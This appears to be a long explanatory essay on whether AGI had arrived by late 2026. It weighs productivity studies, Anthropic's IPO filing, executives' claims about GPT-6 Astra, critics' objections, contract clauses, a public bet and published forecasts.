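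The delay before a new technology raises productivity is probably just as important. Nadella told Patel that the hard part of using AI in large companies would be changing how people work. He gave the example of forecasting at a multinational before computers and email, when staff sent faxes around and somebody turned them into a memo. Spreadsheets would have helped little if the company had kept collecting its numbers by fax. Factories had the same difficulty with electric motors. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the old layout, and the large gains came only decades later, after they had redesigned the buildings.

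Economic data can therefore miss an ability that AI already has. McKinsey's survey came out before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so even if a model released that September could do office work perfectly, the survey would not have shown it. Weak effects on profit are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed most companies, but they are a poor measure of what the newest models could do there.

PYMNTS reports that 68 percent of small businesses that used AI frequently increased their revenue in 2025, compared with 37 percent of those that rarely or never used it. PYMNTS warns that this does not show that AI use caused the increases. Growing businesses may have more money and more reason to try new tools.

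### Faster programmers and finished software

Programming is the easiest place to follow AI's effects from use to output, because developers' work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan described the study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

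At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra code may have made the releases better. Some of it probably waited for people to review and test it, a bottleneck Anthropic also reported in its own research. Downloads are an even less direct measure of ability, because they depend on how much time and interest users have. For example, few people would install a second calendar app even if every calendar app became twice as good.

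Unlike these measures, a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 compared the same kind of work with and without AI under controlled conditions. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent.

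That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for developers returning from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true saving was probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI may have helped most with those. This kind of trial will get harder to run as AI gets more useful and fewer people agree to work without it.

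The first trial still gives a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In the PYMNTS survey, 72 percent of AI users said they got work done faster. They may be right, but METR's developers also thought they were working faster when they were actually slower.

### The dispute over young workers

If AI systems can do people's jobs, employers may hire fewer people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have looked for this effect in records covering millions of workers from ADP, a large US payroll company. They sort occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compare employment by age group. To separate the effect of AI from a company's general troubles, they also compare workers within the same firm. If a bank cuts all its hiring because business is bad, the cuts should affect its jobs equally, regardless of how much of the work AI could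 do.

*No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers. The same researchers' first paper, a year earlier, found a gap of 13 percent. A relative gap of 19 percent does not mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and the comparison group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at 89, a fall of about 11 percent. The paper did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy.

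The main dispute is over what caused the gap. Many of the most exposed jobs can also be done from home, so remote work could explain at least part of it. Beginners learn less when they don't work in person with experienced colleagues, which may make employers prefer people who already know the job. Remote work spread in 2020 and the gap opened after late 2022, but employers may have needed a couple of years to notice that new recruits were learning slowly. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which hurt hiring at technology companies at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

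The comparison within firms rules out a general hiring freeze as the explanation, but not a decision to stop hiring beginners for remote jobs. A better check is to look at occupations that AI can affect but that people cannot do from home. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported in their first paper that the pattern did not depend only on jobs suited to remote work. This is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation, but remote work could still be part of it, because few highly exposed jobs have to be done on site and those few may differ in other ways.

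Employers' own reports and the payroll data can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 percent of the owners who used AI said it had not changed their workforce, 6 percent had cut jobs and 5 percent had added some. The Culled Criterion says the Census paper found that only 2 percent reported a decrease in jobs. But PYMNTS found that small businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. An owner who does not replace a departing assistant may report no job cuts, while a 22-year-old who would have had the job never appears on the payroll.

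Even if AI caused the entire gap, that would not establish general ability. A tool that does only the routine part of a job can reduce the need for beginners, who often do that part. An employer may also stop hiring because it *expects* AI to do the work soon, so employment falls before the ability exists. Nor would rising employment rule out general ability. If AI made legal advice much cheaper and people bought far more of it, law firms might hire more staff even though AI was doing most of what lawyers do now.

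### Anthropic's revenue

Sales are a more direct sign that customers find AI useful. For years, outsiders had to rely on leaks and company statements for sales figures, until Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. A company must publish this prospectus before it sells shares to the US public. Anthropic's shares began trading in November after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

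The figures below come from three accounts of the filing: Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and, for the third quarter, Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
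| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $567 million |

US rules require a prospectus to include audited accounts for full years but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. The audited figures therefore end with the $4.59 billion for 2025, and the $33.3 billion for the following nine months has not yet been audited. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). But its audited accounts for 2025 leaked, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

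These figures are much firmer than the "annualised" revenue that AI companies often announce, which extrapolates a recent month or quarter to a full year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualises to $68 billion, but its revenue over the four quarters to September was about $35 billion.

Anthropic's revenue needs some interpretation. Nearly half of it comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that Anthropic records those sales gross, before the marketplace takes its share. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders and sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest returns to them as payment. Five customers account for about a quarter of the revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its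 usage policies.

Revenue also does not follow ability closely. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent between the second and third quarters, while Claude's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 30 percent. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. A model is just as able after its price is halved, but it brings in less money unless customers use it at least twice as much.

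An AI company's revenue can also grow enormously even if its systems lack general ability. Daily Sabah attributes Anthropic's rise to its early focus on training models to code, and Hindustan Times says much of the recent growth comes from businesses that use Claude for software and office work. Software developers in the United States alone earn more than $200 billion a year, so a system useful only to them could bring in about as much revenue as Anthropic does now.

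That scale is still small by Nadella's standard. Patel calculated that 10 percent growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would add $10 trillion of output a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue is less than 1 percent of that. Customers presumably gain more from Claude than they pay for it, but even a gain of ten times what they pay would be only about 7 percent of that $10 trillion.

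## Declarations, expert panels and forecasts

Someone has to weigh the evidence and judge whether a system is AGI, because neither a test score nor a company's accounts can settle the question. Other people then treat that judgement as further evidence. It is most useful when the person making it has information that outsiders lack and applies a standard that outsiders could apply themselves. The executives who announced AGI in September 2026 may have had such information, but they did not state a standard.

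### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives the full quotation. Brockman ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra met their own definition, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

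He was vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, which never came. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. A claim that covers three models and lets each listener choose the definition is almost impossible to refute. It still provides some evidence, though weak, because Brockman had used Astra before outsiders could and was impressed.

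Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a more cautious essay about Astra, "An Alien Mind". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* interprets the essay as making clear that the company had not yet reached AGI.

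Such disagreement does not prove that AGI has yet to arrive. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) argues that it does, because a real arrival would have ended the debate. But biologists know a great deal about viruses and still disagree about whether they are alive, because they mean different things by "alive".

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, was less guarded than Brockman. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra, and promised 400,000 more of his company's processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he deleted a post saying Astra was trained on 300,000 chips, then gave the number as 100,000.

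Huang had already announced AGI once that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," he replied, and pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to keep that value. Fortune (2026) notes that few researchers accept this definition. AGI cannot have arrived both in March and with Astra in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by it. Fridman's test also looked hard to meet, since one AI struggled to run a much smaller business. Huxiu reports that the AI, which ran a shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months.

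Nvidia sells more chips if its customers believe that AGI has arrived. Huang's claim could still be true, but he gave no definition or evidence, so readers can rely only on his authority. In a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus called such claims "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus agreed that Astra was a large advance in areas such as programming but said it fell short of the conventional definitions of AGI.

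Two Australian researchers gave Information Age different reasons for doubt. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone can test that prediction, and a single example would refute the claim that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities, though not the claim that it matches most. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support a verdict on Astra. If she is right, nobody can show that Astra is not AGI either.

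### Which tests Astra has taken

The AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence, so it compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, none of which the field generally accepts.

Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. Failing more than half of AutomationBench weakens the case that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems".

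The Society often had no direct evidence of how Astra would perform on the older proposals. It could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Other proposals require a body, such as the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Missing results do not count as failures, and Astra would probably do well in a typed conversation, but a claim of general ability also covers the abilities that have not been tested.

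The comparison also separates what Astra did from what related models did. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, so many readers probably connected the two. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society concludes that when several systems show different abilities, no single system necessarily has them all.

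A company could answer by connecting its models so that each request goes to the right one. Burnell and colleagues might then count the whole as one system, while Nilsson would have rejected a collection of narrow programs. Either way, the company would have to build and test the combined system, not just add together the results it announced for separate models.

### The argument that AGI is already here

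Some people who were not launching a chip or a model have also argued that AGI exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the case in 2023, though Agüera y Arcas works for Google. They argued that one model could attempt almost any subject, and they compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but historians now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and the machines that followed were better examples of the same thing.

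The analogy with ENIAC is imperfect. ENIAC was general in the precise sense that, with enough time and storage, it could carry out any calculation a modern computer can. A language model of 2023 covered a wide range of subjects, but it could not do every intellectual task just by working longer. If it lost track of a long argument, more time often led to more mistakes. Nobody had proved that its remaining gaps were only a matter of speed.

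A newer version appeared as a comment in Nature in February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that people demand more of machines than of each other. Nobody has to be perfect, know every field or match the best specialist to be called generally intelligent. Einstein, for example, could not have held a conversation in Mandarin. They reasoned that since we judge other people's general intelligence by what they say and do, we should judge machines the same way. They concluded that current models already met that standard by conversing on a wide range of subjects, giving expert-level answers and doing useful work in science.

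Critics can accept that standard, apply it equally to people and machines, and still reject the conclusion. Human abilities tend to go together, so a good conversation is stronger evidence of a person's other abilities than of a model's. GPT-5, for example, could discuss almost anything but kept no memory of it. In an April 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the missing pieces, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

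Brockman gave the best answer to this objection in the Stratechery interview. In his view, it matters whether a system learns from its user and adapts, but whether it stores what it learns in its internal settings or in notes to itself is a detail. He was surprised by how much models had achieved with notes and short contexts.

Accepting the argument also makes the term less useful. If breadth is enough, AGI arrived with the chatbots of 2023, and the word no longer distinguishes a model that wrote poor mathematics from one that helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Forrester tries to keep both points by saying that AGI is here but barely competent, though people would then need another word for what many of them had been waiting for.

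### The case for dropping the term

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of AI ability will bring sudden effects on the economy or on security. They contrasted AGI with the first nuclear test, whose success was obvious. An AI system's effects depend on what people build around it and how institutions change, which takes years, so nobody could recognise AGI by its effects on the day of its release. The lag between firms' adoption of AI and any effect on their profits fits this view.

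*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that sharing the term makes researchers appear to share a goal. It also argues that the term makes questions that are partly about values, such as whose work counts, look technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue several and involve more people in choosing them. Johnson made a related point about the Charter, arguing that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

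Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the word "general". He argued in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised, and seems general only because people do not notice the problems they cannot conceive of. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that no finite mind is good at everything, but that the human brain can learn an enormous range of things for which evolution did not prepare it, including chess and aircraft design. LeCun's point is a good objection to a definition that requires success at every possible task, but a much weaker objection to one that compares a machine with people.

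Laws, contracts and forecasts need a threshold somewhere, but it does not have to be AGI. People usually defend the term on the practical ground that a disputed threshold may be better than none. The European Union's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. This measure is crude, but a company can work out whether it applies.

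When OpenAI launched Astra, it designated the model its first to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Axios describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. As a result, OpenAI limited access to the model's most powerful cyber abilities. Brockman's remark about AGI led to no such decision. The narrower cybersecurity threshold was more useful because people had agreed in advance what to do when a model crossed it.

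### A threshold in a contract

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' years of attempts to write AGI into a contract. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI mentioned licensing "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, while its Charter defined AGI by economically valuable work. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement instead said OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

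Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, though people could still disagree about what "able to generate" means. The test also has little to do with general ability. A very popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without being able to learn a new job, and a system that could do any job might earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended both OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, so the companies had opposite interests and neither could be trusted to judge alone. The announcement did not state what standard the panel would use. The panel also could not have served as a general warning that AGI had arrived, because it would verify only a declaration that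 OpenAI chose to make.

In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft describes the latest terms, announced in April 2026, which depend on dates and a spending cap.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress the technology makes |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032, no longer exclusive |
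| Microsoft's rights to research methods | until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 | not mentioned |
| Who decides on AGI | an independent panel, after a declaration by OpenAI | nobody |

Two companies with billions of dollars at stake thus found that they could do without the threshold. This weakens the argument that contracts need one, but it does not show that a panel could never have worked, since no panel ever had to rule.

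### Ten tasks and a pass mark

Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, based their threshold on a list of tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out ten, and a panel of judges will decide how many AI can do by the end of 2027. If AI can do eight or more, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

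Seven of the tasks are things that capable people do:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines
- convert written proofs into a form that a computer can check

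The remaining tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. An AI that does everything on the list above scores seven, so Brundage also needs it to complete at least one of these prize-level tasks. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post objected that this is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and Forrester makes the same objection.

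Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the Hendrycks team's definition, which asks only for the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks instead. He did not invent those tasks to exclude Astra, because the bet was public in January 2025, before the Hendrycks definition and long before Astra. But a critic with two published standards can still choose the harder one after seeing a result. Marcus could avoid that suspicion by reporting how a system does on both.

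The bet is on whether "there exist AI systems" that can do eight tasks, which seems to allow one system to write the novel and another the program. If so, Brundage could win without any single system showing the breadth that AGI requires. Marcus used stricter wording in a forecast listed in *2025 in AI predictions*, predicting that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

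Judges will still have to interpret the tasks. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis probably does not qualify as a Nobel-calibre discovery, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and a mathematician guided Claude for weeks. A comparable result in chemistry, with less help, would be harder to judge, and the panel might have to decide whether choosing the question counts as human involvement.

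Brundage was confident enough to risk ten times as much as Marcus. On the money alone, he needed a 20,000/22,000 chance of winning, or about 91 percent, to break even. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance. The same page lists a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because the second question has a much lower threshold and allows two more years. Both forecasts are too old to use as current odds.

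### Forecasts beside their definitions

Metaculus, a site where people compete to make accurate predictions, has two long-running questions about general AI. Each requires one system to pass four tests and to be unified enough to discuss its own performance on them, so a set of separate programs would not qualify.

A "weakly general" system has to pass four tests: a typed imitation game, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which it must learn in less than 100 hours of play. The full "general" system has to pass a two-hour imitation game against judges who try to expose it, answer examination questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

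Such criteria make a forecast easy to score, but they can miss what people care about. The SAT test allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. A modern model's training data includes much of the internet and almost certainly contains more than that, so the model could fail to qualify however good its mathematics. When the question resolves may also depend on when somebody runs the tests.

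For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, when AGI would arrive. Its standard for AGI is much higher than an ordinary person's ability, as the table shows. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The expert panel's median probability of that was 80 percent. The experts' figures therefore imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, that AGI arrives by 2050, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates their confidence.

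Hassabis, by contrast, has moved his forecast earlier. Tom's Guide reports that he gave a range of five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and more recently 2028 or 2029. He has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, which is a reason to read his dates with some care.

Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent after the scientific results of late November 2026, according to Inc. Russia. That raises his odds from 1 to about 1.86, which implies that he thought the new evidence nearly twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Inc. Russia did not give the definition he used. The one he has long favoured requires only that a system can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

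| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | August 2028 | one system that passes four tests, none of which needs a body |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | October 2032 | one system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
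| Hassabis (2026) | 2028 or 2029 | no precise test; he has named continuous learning, memory and consistency as missing |
| Legg (late 2026) | 65 percent by 2028 | not stated; probably the tasks that people can typically do |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The earliest and latest dates in the table are about 22 years apart. Some of that gap must come from the definitions. On the DeepMind scale, Legg's usual definition corresponds to Competent AGI, while the Institute's survey definition requires at least Expert performance in every occupation of the kind it covers. Requiring every occupation makes the definition much harder to satisfy. A system with a 99 percent chance of meeting the standard in any one of 100 occupations would have only a 37 percent chance of meeting it in all of them if the chances were independent. Both forecasts could therefore be right, with Legg's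 system arriving in 2028 and the Institute's in 2050.

On Metaculus, the harder definition adds a little over four years to the forecast. This is a rough estimate of the definition's effect, since both forecasts come from the same site and the same month. The Institute's two groups consist of different people using the same definition, and their forecasts differ by only three years. Both differences are much smaller than 22 years. The rest of the 22-year gap could come from differences between the Institute's panel and Metaculus users, from the particular severity of the Institute's definition, or from timing, because the Institute's experts and the Metaculus forecasters answered before Astra's launch and Legg revised his estimate after it. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

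An older survey shows that wording alone can change a forecast by far more than four years. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by any real difference between the two achievements. Many respondents probably pictured different things when they read the two words.

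Forecasts without a definition are even harder to use. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but adds that the jagged abilities of AI systems make it difficult to judge. The same collection includes a bet by the programmer Victor Taelin, who defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. His forecast for 2025 was false, and his definition made that easy to see. But under the same definition, Claude's work on the Riemann Hypothesis a year later would give it a good claim to be AGI, which few people who use the term would accept.
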